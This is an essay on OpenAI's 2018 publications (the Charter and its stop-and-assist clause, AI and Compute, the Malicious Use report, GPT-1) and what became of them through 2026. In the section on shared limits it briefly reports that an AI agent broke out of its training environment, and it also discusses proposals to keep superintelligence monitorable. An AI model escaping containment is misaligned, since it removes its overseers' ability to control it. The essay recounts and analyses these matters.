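# OpenAI's blog in 2018: the Charter, AI safety via debate, AI and Compute, and GPT-1

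## Musk's departure and the rising need for computing power

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and make it benefit everyone. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In July 2017 the laboratory had 55 staff. It relied on donations, receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). On its blog in 2018, OpenAI published a charter, proposed ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, and presented several new systems, including the language model GPT-1.

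Those systems were neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting these numbers until the network does its task well. Compute means the arithmetic operations that training takes, or the hardware that performs them, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 10^20 operations. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. In self-play, it does this by competing against copies of itself. OpenAI had used self-play to train a bot for the video game Dota 2, and in August 2017 the bot beat leading players in one-on-one matches.

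### Musk leaves the board

On 20 February 2018, OpenAI (2018) published *OpenAI supporters*, a post thanking its donors. After naming new donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Gabe Newell, whose company makes Dota 2, OpenAI announced that Musk would leave the board but continue to donate and advise. It said that Tesla, his car company, was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". The remaining directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky. OpenAI also said it would set out its principles, which it did that April in the Charter, and spend more on people and compute.

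Judging by the emails that OpenAI (2024) released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, the spending and the departure were closely connected. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and the company chose the emails and wrote the commentary between them, so there may well be others that would change this conclusion.

In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that massive clusters of machines were worth getting but mattered less than ideas. By 12 July 2017 he had changed his mind. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose the thread of anything longer. The available hardware therefore limits what anyone can discover. Engineers had only recently become able to speed up a single experiment by joining many GPUs together. Before that, Google's enormous stock of chips had given it little advantage over a university.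 OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000.

He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year, with exponential growth in hardware spending after that. He thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts the capital cost of one Anthropic-Amazon data centre at $35 billion. Sutskever's bet on hardware has held up much better than his prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

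A nonprofit could hardly raise money on that scale, and over the summer Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would control it. Musk had a public benefit corporation registered on 15 September 2017, and he wanted to be its chief executive and hold more than half the equity. OpenAI wrote in its commentary that he "demanded" absolute control, but the email it published as evidence is milder. In it, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and he expected his influence to fall to 25% on a board of sixteen.

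Sutskever and Brockman were not reassured. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

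According to OpenAI, Musk then proposed merging the laboratory into Tesla, with an initial budget of a billion dollars. The staff did not want to work at Tesla. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw two ways to avoid this, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both. He warned that unless things changed, he would cut his involvement to near zero and say so publicly.

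Brockman's reply that evening is the best single statement of OpenAI's thinking at the start of 2018. He wrote that OpenAI would need custom chips, a massive data centre and the best software team, and would have 900 staff by the end of 2020. For software, he named one "credible path", self-play in a competitive environment with many agents, which he thought the Dota bot and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had validated. His plan did not include language models. He also wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because the moral high ground was its biggest tool, but he reported that people had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

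Musk left three weeks later. The conflict with Tesla cited in the public announcement was therefore real, but the announcement left out the failed negotiation over control and Musk's belief that OpenAI could not win. On 17 December 2018 Altman sent him a friendly update, reporting fast progress on language, a deal in the works to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and enough money for about two years. Musk had not changed his mind. Nine days later he wrote that without a dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions per year immediately. OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with capped returns in March 2019.

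Musk tells the story differently. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes his testimony that "It's not OK to steal a charity." He had put in $38 million, and on his account Altman and Brockman betrayed a shared vision of a nonprofit and shifted to making money behind his back. OpenAI's own selection of emails offers him some support, since it includes a September 2017 message in which he refuses to fund a startup. But it also shows that he had set up a for-profit corporation five days earlier.

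The court never decided between these accounts. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, leaving open whether OpenAI's leaders broke a binding promise. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*). The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the deadline passed is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

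### AI and Compute

Three months after Musk left, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured how fast the need for hardware was growing. OpenAI published their result, *AI and compute* (2018), on 16 May. They reasoned that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that only compute is easy to measure. They counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the size of data centres, because they thought this was most likely to track how powerful the best models were.

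Few papers reported it, so they estimated it in one of two ways. Where a paper described the network fully, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples the network processed. Otherwise they took the number of GPUs, the chips' rated speed and the days of training, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, allows both. Its creators trained it for five to six days on two GPUs:

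2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

Counting operations instead, AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, at 0.75 billion add-multiply steps per image. Each step is two operations, and learning from an image costs about three times as much as merely classifying it:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

Both totals are OpenAI's and differ slightly from the exact products because of rounding. They agree closely. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, and in most cases they also checked with the researchers who had trained the system.

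Their chart shows fifteen systems, from AlexNet to DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero at the end of 2017. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, compute rose more than 300,000-fold. The line of best fit doubles every 3.4 months, which is roughly a tenfold rise each year. The first version of the post, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves, gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and as 3.43 in the caption. Moore's Law, a rule of thumb for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold rise over the same period if taken as a doubling every two years. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959 and found that the compute used in AI had doubled roughly every two years until 2012.

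The increase came partly from better chips, but mainly from researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and remained willing to pay for them. Before 2014, most of the results on the chart used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used ten to a hundred. After that, specialised chips and new methods let researchers use far more computing power.

Amodei and Hernandez thought the growth in training compute could continue for a while. Startups were designing chips for AI, and some of the new methods for spreading work across machines could be combined to multiply their gains. The hardware for the largest training runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world's hardware budget was a trillion dollars a year. Companies also used most of their AI chips to run finished models and could switch some of them to training. Eventually, though, cost would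 limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. Amodei and Hernandez concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term, and that work to address safety and malicious use should therefore start at once.

Brockman was less cautious when he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware technology alone.

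### What became of the trend

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published that July, Carey (2018) calculated what it would cost to continue the trend for five more years. Compute per experiment was growing tenfold every year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million. At that pace, a private company would reach $20 billion, about the whole annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government would reach $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it once spent on the atomic bomb, in five or six years. New hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last between 3.5 and 10 more years, and stressed that these were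 upper limits.

The trend ended sooner than that. In 2022 researchers repeated the measurement on 93 systems, from AlexNet to those of February that year, and found a doubling time of 5.7 months. Their data up to the end of 2017 gave 3.7 months, roughly reproducing OpenAI's result. The longer period explains part of the difference, but the researchers preferred another explanation, that around late 2015 a few rich laboratories had begun training models on a much larger scale than everyone else. By this account, OpenAI had fitted a single line to both groups, with ordinary systems at the beginning and DeepMind's much larger ones at the end, which made the line too steep to project forward. In the 2022 data, AlphaGo Zero remained the largest training run for nearly four years, until August 2021.

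The estimated doubling time therefore depended more on which systems happened to be at the end of the line than on the stated error of a factor of 2 to 3. Over eighteen doublings, an error of a factor of three at one end shifts the doubling time by only about a third of a month.

Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero is 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 operations. If the 2018 trend had continued, nine years of doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied this by 3.6 billion, to about 6 × 10^32 operations in late 2026 (3 × 10^32 with the original 3.5 months). The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, from xAI, the company Musk started in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly a millionth of what the trend predicts.

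Recent figures for training compute are often estimates, because the leading laboratories have mostly stopped publishing them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 operations to train, assuming 200,000 high-end GPUs running for three months at 40% of their rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database gives margins of error from a factor of 3 for records marked confident to a factor of 30 for speculative ones, far less than a factor of a million.

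Brockman's five-year forecast was also wrong. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the trend line would have reached about 9 × 10^28 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25, about four thousand times less.

According to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, compute for the leading language models has still grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Readers who concluded from the 2018 post only that compute would keep growing much faster than Moore's Law were right, but the gap between fivefold and elevenfold annual growth compounds each year.

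Money has not become a hard barrier at the level Carey described. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $490 million, a fortieth of his ceiling for private spending. Carey also took a middling estimate of the computing needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, about 7 million petaflop/s-days, and found that the trend would pass it within 3.5 years. Training Grok 4 took nearly 6 million, so computing use has grown about as far as he calculated, but over roughly twice the time.

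### How many chips one training run can use

The growth in compute depended on using more chips to train a single model, and in May 2018 nobody knew how far that would scale. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Amodei gave a partial answer on 14 December in OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018).

A network learns by small corrections to its numbers. To make each correction, the computer takes a batch of training examples and calculates the gradient, the direction in which to change the numbers so that the network's errors shrink. The simplest way to use many chips is to split the batch among them, so that twice as many chips can process a batch twice as large in the same time. This helps only if the larger batch gives a better correction, and past some size it doesn't, because the extra examples mostly duplicate information already in the batch.

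The gradient noise scale estimates where that point lies. Write G for the true gradient, the one that all possible data would give, and g for the gradient from a single example. Then

B_noise = E[ |g − G|² ] / |G|²

where E means the average over examples. The top of the fraction measures how much single examples disagree with the truth, and the bottom measures how strong the true signal is. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the squared error by B, so the noise left in the correction, relative to the signal, is B_noise/B. Suppose the noise scale is 1,000. With a batch of 100 the noise is ten times the signal, and doubling the batch helps almost as much as taking two separate steps. With a batch of 10,000 the noise is already down to a tenth, and ten times more chips would buy very little.

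McCandlish and colleagues tested this on image recognition, language modelling, Atari games and Dota. They trained at many batch sizes, retuned the size of the corrections for each, and timed how long the system took to reach a fixed level, such as a score of 1,000 in the Atari game Beam Rider. At small batch sizes, doubling the number of chips halved the training time without increasing total compute, but at large ones, adding chips did not speed up training. The noise scale roughly predicted the batch size at which the speedup levelled off.

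The gradient noise scale varied in a way that favoured bigger projects. It typically rose tenfold or more during training, as the network moved from learning obvious features to subtle ones. It was also higher for harder tasks. The best batch size for full five-against-five Dota was more than 10,000 times that for the simple game Pong. There were preliminary signs that more capable models had higher values too. If so, training could make use of more chips as AI improved, and OpenAI concluded that this would help drive "continued fast exponential growth in training compute".

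Later evidence has supported the technical point. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the noise scale still gave the ideal batch size, which had reached one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the largest models at the end of training. Training could therefore use more chips, but the record for the largest run had by then stood since 2017, probably because too few laboratories were willing to pay for a bigger one.

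## The Malicious Use report and the Charter

On 20 February 2018, the day it announced Musk's departure, OpenAI also published *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), a post introducing a hundred-page report that OpenAI's Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei had helped to write. The report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), covers how societies could forecast, prevent and limit the harm that people might do by using AI against others. Miles Brundage worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to Cussins's *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (2018), the report had 26 authors from 14 institutions and began with a two-day workshop in Oxford.

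*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only intentional harm, using technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It leaves out accidents and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety to get ahead of one another. It describes that danger as real and urgent, and OpenAI addressed it two months later in its Charter.

### How AI would change attacks

The Malicious Use report bases its argument on the properties of AI systems. Once a system can do a task, its owner can run many copies cheaply. The system may do the task better than any person, and using it puts distance between the attacker and the victim. New methods spread fast. AI systems also have weaknesses, for example that images that look normal to people can fool a classifier.

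Brundage and colleagues concluded from this that existing threats would expand. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled labour, so criminals save it for valuable targets. If software did the research and writing, many more people could carry out such attacks against many more victims, even without speaking the victims' language.

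The Malicious Use report also predicted new threats. Software might steer every drone in a swarm, which no team of people could do, and imitate a stranger's voice, which few people can. Defenders who adopted AI would expose themselves to attacks on their AI systems. Someone could alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it, and if many vehicles ran the same system, they could all fail at once.

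Finally, Brundage and colleagues expected the typical attack to change. Attackers usually have to choose between doing something well and doing it often, and ordinary phishing is profitable only because criminals send so much of it. Automation weakens that trade-off, so attacks would become more effective and more finely targeted. They would also be harder to trace and would exploit flaws in AI systems more often.

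The Malicious Use report examined these changes in digital, physical and political security, using invented scenarios that were not meant as firm forecasts. In one, criminals use neural networks to find software flaws and extort €300 each from tens of millions of people. In another, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb joins a ministry's own robots, sweeps floors with them, and then approaches the finance minister. The section on political security covered surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. Its greatest concern was authoritarian states, but it warned that democracies might also lose the ability to hold truthful public debates.

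The four recommendations are mild by comparison. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on. The field should borrow good practices from computer security, such as hiring people to attack its own systems. It should also bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

### Whether to withhold research

The two or so pages on whether to publish research openly mattered most for OpenAI's later conduct. In 2018 machine learning researchers published much of their work openly, often with the source code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication or not publish at all. There was a precedent in computer security, where people who find a serious flaw often tell the software's developers first and give them time to fix it. The report suggested assessing the risks of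 sensitive research before publication, or sharing it only with organisations that met certain standards. It also suggested that a central provider could let customers use a system without seeing how it worked, which is how most leading laboratories now sell access to their models.

A program that finds holes in software is as useful to the people who patch them as to the people who break in, so keeping it secret deprives defenders of it too. Secrecy also slows science, because other researchers can't build on the result. And it may not hold attackers back for long; Brundage and colleagues noted that other people often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks.

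The Malicious Use report accepted most of this. It proposed no rule, and asked only for a discussion of when the reasons against sharing might outweigh the reasons for it. It warned laboratories not to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and said anyone who restricted sharing on these grounds should explain why in public. For defenders, it suggested selective sharing, which would let trusted organisations use offensive research to look for vulnerabilities without making it widely available. This helps the trusted organisations but not a small company left out of the group, and somebody has to decide which organisations to include.

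A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the successor to GPT-1, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called this fear "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing each more capable system in turn so that society can adjust. GPT-2 does seem to have been too weak to do much damage, but we can learn little from that about how to handle a stronger model.

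A stronger case for waiting came in April 2026, when Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. The newsletter author thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #16* that it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, and that Anthropic had teamed up with leading cybersecurity companies to fix them. The case was much stronger than GPT-2's because Anthropic had actual flaws that defenders could repair while access was limited, whereas OpenAI had been guessing about harm. The limited release also closely resembles the ransomware scenario that Brundage and colleagues described, in which big companies and some governments get new flaw-finding tools a year or two before criminals do.

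### The Charter

When OpenAI launched, Altman said that anything it developed would be available to everyone, and Musk said that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Within weeks, Brockman was describing openness as a tactic that could change and saying that only the mission was fixed. The Charter made this position official in April 2018. That month Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, testified about AI policy to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, as part of the same effort to prepare people outside OpenAI for what it expected.

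The Charter fits on one page. It states OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and sets out four principles that OpenAI said it had refined over two years with advice from people inside and outside the organization. It defines AGI by whether it outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". This avoids arguments about whether a machine understands anything, but no one could use the definition as a test. OpenAI did not say whether "most" refers to the number of jobs or to their value, or whether a system that can do only office work would qualify. People can therefore disagree in good faith about how close AGI is, which matters later in the Charter.

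Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Concentration of power was already a practical concern after the dispute with Musk over who would control the laboratory. OpenAI added that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must. Humanity cannot sue to enforce such a duty, and in practice it is mostly state attorneys general who can hold an American charity to its purpose. OpenAI, which would have investors within a year, also said that it expected to need substantial resources and would try to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders.

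In the Charter's "Long-term safety" section, OpenAI promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to get other developers to use that research. The section also contains the stop-and-assist clause.

"Technical leadership" is the principle most open to dispute. OpenAI claimed that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effect on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". There is a good argument for this, since researchers can't study the failures of systems they don't have, and governments and competitors listen more to a laboratory that builds the best ones. But every laboratory can reason the same way, and each one that does adds another competitor to the race that OpenAI said it feared. Whether OpenAI's safety work was worth the added competition depends on how much its entry sped up the others, and the Charter contains nothing on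 this.

Under "cooperative orientation", OpenAI promised to work with other institutions and provide public goods, which at the time meant publishing most of its research. It expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Leading laboratories do publish much less now, but commercial secrecy would have produced the same result, so it is hard to tell the two motives apart, as Brundage and colleagues had warned.

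### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the late stages of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but it suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

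A laboratory that is a year ahead can spend that year testing its system only if the laboratory behind it doesn't use the time to catch up. A follower that has promised to stop competing gives the leader this time, and adds its own researchers and computers to the work. The promise was also easy to make in 2018. Nobody knew who would be ahead, and OpenAI had no shareholders. Unlike nearly all companies, it would also count its mission as fulfilled, under its Charter, if its work helped someone else to build safe AGI.

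A promise like this can have some force even if no court would enforce it, since people who join a laboratory because of it can leave. Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure worked at OpenAI. In passages quoted by thezvi from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that executives once discussed getting countries to compete in funding OpenAI, and dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was never serious about it.

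The objection is that OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is value-aligned and close enough to building AGI for the clause to apply. It would have to decide this when it had the most to lose by stopping, after years of competing with the people it was now supposed to help, and it could easily conclude that the rival was not quite careful enough. Rivals can foresee this, so the promise gives them little reason to slow down, and the race continues even if OpenAI is sincere.

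The example trigger doesn't solve the problem. If the odds were the same in both years, a better-than-even chance over two years would mean about 29% a year, and well-informed people can disagree about whether the yearly odds are 15% or 40%. The trigger also works badly with several rivals. If three rivals each had a 30% chance of being the first to build AGI within two years, there would be a 90% chance that one of them succeeded, yet none would have reached the trigger. If "success" means building AGI at all, first or not, all three could reach the trigger together, and the clause includes no rule for choosing between them. OpenAI seems to have pictured a single leader well ahead of everyone else.

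OpenAI could have closed these gaps by naming an outside judge, or by signing agreements with other laboratories while the outcome was still unclear. Because it left the details for later, the objection seems to me the stronger argument when applied to the clause as written, though not to the idea behind it.

### What became of the clause

Stopping became more expensive for OpenAI in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which capped first-round investors' returns at a hundred times their investment. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI also restated the clause, saying it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization" even if investors received nothing. OpenAI was more candid about the money here than in the Charter, but "willing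 to merge" is weaker than a commitment to stop competing.

Amodei had pressed for the clause from the beginning, according to his notes, as described in the business newsletter Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker investigation. When Microsoft was preparing to invest in 2019, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to keep it. That June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision allowing Microsoft to block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he told the New Yorker. Altman denied that the provision existed when Amodei confronted him, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) adds that OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Sutskever, had compiled memos about Altman's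 conduct.

Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he is not a neutral witness, but a court or a journalist could check a contract provision. If Microsoft did have this power, OpenAI could no longer promise by itself to hand over the whole organisation, which seriously weakened the clause. Even without a merger, though, OpenAI could have kept its Charter promise to stop competing and to help, for example by ending its own training runs and sharing its research.

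Farrow and Marantz suggest that the clause arguably already applied by June 2025, when Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rise of superintelligence. That would support the view that AGI was near. But the clause requires OpenAI to help only if a particular rival is about to get there first and OpenAI considers that rival safe. Altman's sentence establishes neither. The weakness of this argument is that OpenAI could keep making it until a rival succeeded.

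Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, about three weeks after the New Yorker investigation. Its five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission is the same as in the Charter, but the stop-and-assist clause is missing. Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This is broader than the clause in one respect, because it does not depend on a rival being ahead. But Altman did not specify what would trigger such collaboration or promise that OpenAI would give up its own project. He also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, yet he did not mention the Charter or explain what had happened to the clause.

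As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has not repealed the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. The Charter may also have more legal weight than before. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, those conditions require the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice.

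OpenAI now has some means of stopping itself, and officials outside the company have an interest in whether it uses them. It has published no plan for helping a rival. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still stood by the clause and to describe its preparations. According to Tech Brew, people inside OpenAI told the New Yorker that the Charter no longer guides the company.

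### From one laboratory's promise to shared limits

By the summer of 2026 several laboratories were nearly level in the lead, and a promise to step aside for a single leader no longer fitted well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among American developers that AI might soon need to slow down, and that none of them could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development.

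On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits for every laboratory. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

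They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. This is a change of emphasis from OpenAI's 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might require something like global surveillance.

Shared limits would avoid some of the clause's difficulties. Nobody would have to work out who is ahead or whether a competitor has good values, and a cautious laboratory wouldn't simply lose its place to a reckless one. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors in September, when an AI agent broke out of the closed environment where the company was training it and OpenAI responded by suspending both training and tests of its strongest models.

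Enforcement is as unresolved as it was in 2018. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary under the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes a little too far, since a laboratory that accepted the rule and could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop. But he has a point until somebody other than the laboratories decides what is adequate.

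## The systems trained in 2018: OpenAI Five, GPT-1 and Dactyl

OpenAI had committed in its Charter to working at the cutting edge of AI. In the summer of 2018 it announced three systems. GPT-1 (11 June) was a language model, OpenAI Five (25 June) played the video game Dota 2, and Dactyl (30 July) controlled a robot hand. OpenAI saw OpenAI Five and Dactyl as steps along its main route to AGI, but ChatGPT and its successors descend from GPT-1.

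### GPT-1

In 2018 most programs that answered questions or compared sentences learned from hand-labelled examples. Labelling is slow and expensive, while unlabelled text is nearly free. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues proposed that one network learn most of what it needs from raw text, then learn each task from a small labelled set.

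GPT-1 was a transformer, a design that Google researchers had introduced for translation in 2017. It turned each token into a list of 768 numbers and revised the lists in 12 layers. In each layer, a step called attention calculated how relevant the other tokens were to the current one and mixed in information from them in proportion. GPT-1 used only the decoder half of the original design, in which a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. Without this restriction, the network could have copied the word it was supposed to predict. It had about 117 million adjustable numbers.

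Pretraining adjusted those numbers, written Θ, to make the following sum as large as possible over a long text of tokens u₁, u₂ and so on:

L₁ = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

P is the probability that the network gives to the actual next token, given the k tokens before it. A probability of 0.1 adds −2.3 to the sum, while 0.9 adds only −0.1. The text came from more than 7,000 unpublished books, including a lot of romance and fantasy, and the network went through them 100 times in sequences of 512 tokens. Radford and colleagues wanted books because they contain long passages of continuous text. Another dataset of about the same size had its sentences shuffled, so a network couldn't learn from it how one page relates to the next.

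For fine-tuning, they added one small layer that turns the network's output into a label. Given labelled examples, each a text x₁ … xₘ with its correct label y, training now maximised

L₂ = Σ log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ)

L₃ = L₂ + λL₁, with λ = 0.5

The second line means that the network kept training on prediction, at half weight, while it learned the task. Three passes through the labelled data were usually enough.

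The remaining problem was how to feed very different tasks to a network that accepts only a single run of text. In entailment, for example, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, the second describes a man driving down a lonely road, and the correct label is contradiction. Radford and colleagues joined the two sentences into one string, with a marker at the start, a separator between them and a marker at the end. The new layer used the network's output at the end marker to give a probability for each of the three labels. For a multiple-choice question, they made one string per answer and compared the scores. Earlier systems had often needed a specially designed network for each kind of task.

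GPT-1 beat the best previous results on 9 of 12 benchmarks. The largest gain was on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the score rose from 35.0 to 45.4. GPT-1 also did much better on tasks that require following several sentences at once. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5% on choosing the right ending for a short story. On reading comprehension questions from school exams, it rose from 53.3% to 59.0%, where the previous best result came from combining nine models. GPT-1 fell short of the previous best on film-review sentiment, on one of three paraphrase tests, and on a small entailment dataset of 2,490 examples, where it scored 56.0% compared with 61.7%.

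To see which parts of the method mattered, Radford and colleagues changed them one at a time and averaged the scores on eight tasks. The full system averaged 74.7. Removing pretraining lowered the average to 59.9, and replacing the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running memory, lowered it to 69.1. The extra prediction term in L₃, used in fine-tuning, mattered least. Removing it raised the average to 75.0. The term helped on the larger datasets but mostly hurt on the small ones.

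With hindsight, the most interesting tests were the ones without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This method was right about 80% of the time. On reading comprehension, the untuned model scored lower than a crude method that matches words in a sliding window. But its scores on such tests rose steadily during pretraining, although nobody was training it on those tasks. Radford and colleagues suggested that a model learns to do many tasks because doing them helps it predict text.

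Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs. OpenAI estimated this at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, using the same rule of thumb as in *AI and compute*. It said there was significant room for improvement from more compute and data, since it had used only one machine and about 5 GB of text. It released the model so that others would not have to repeat the pretraining.

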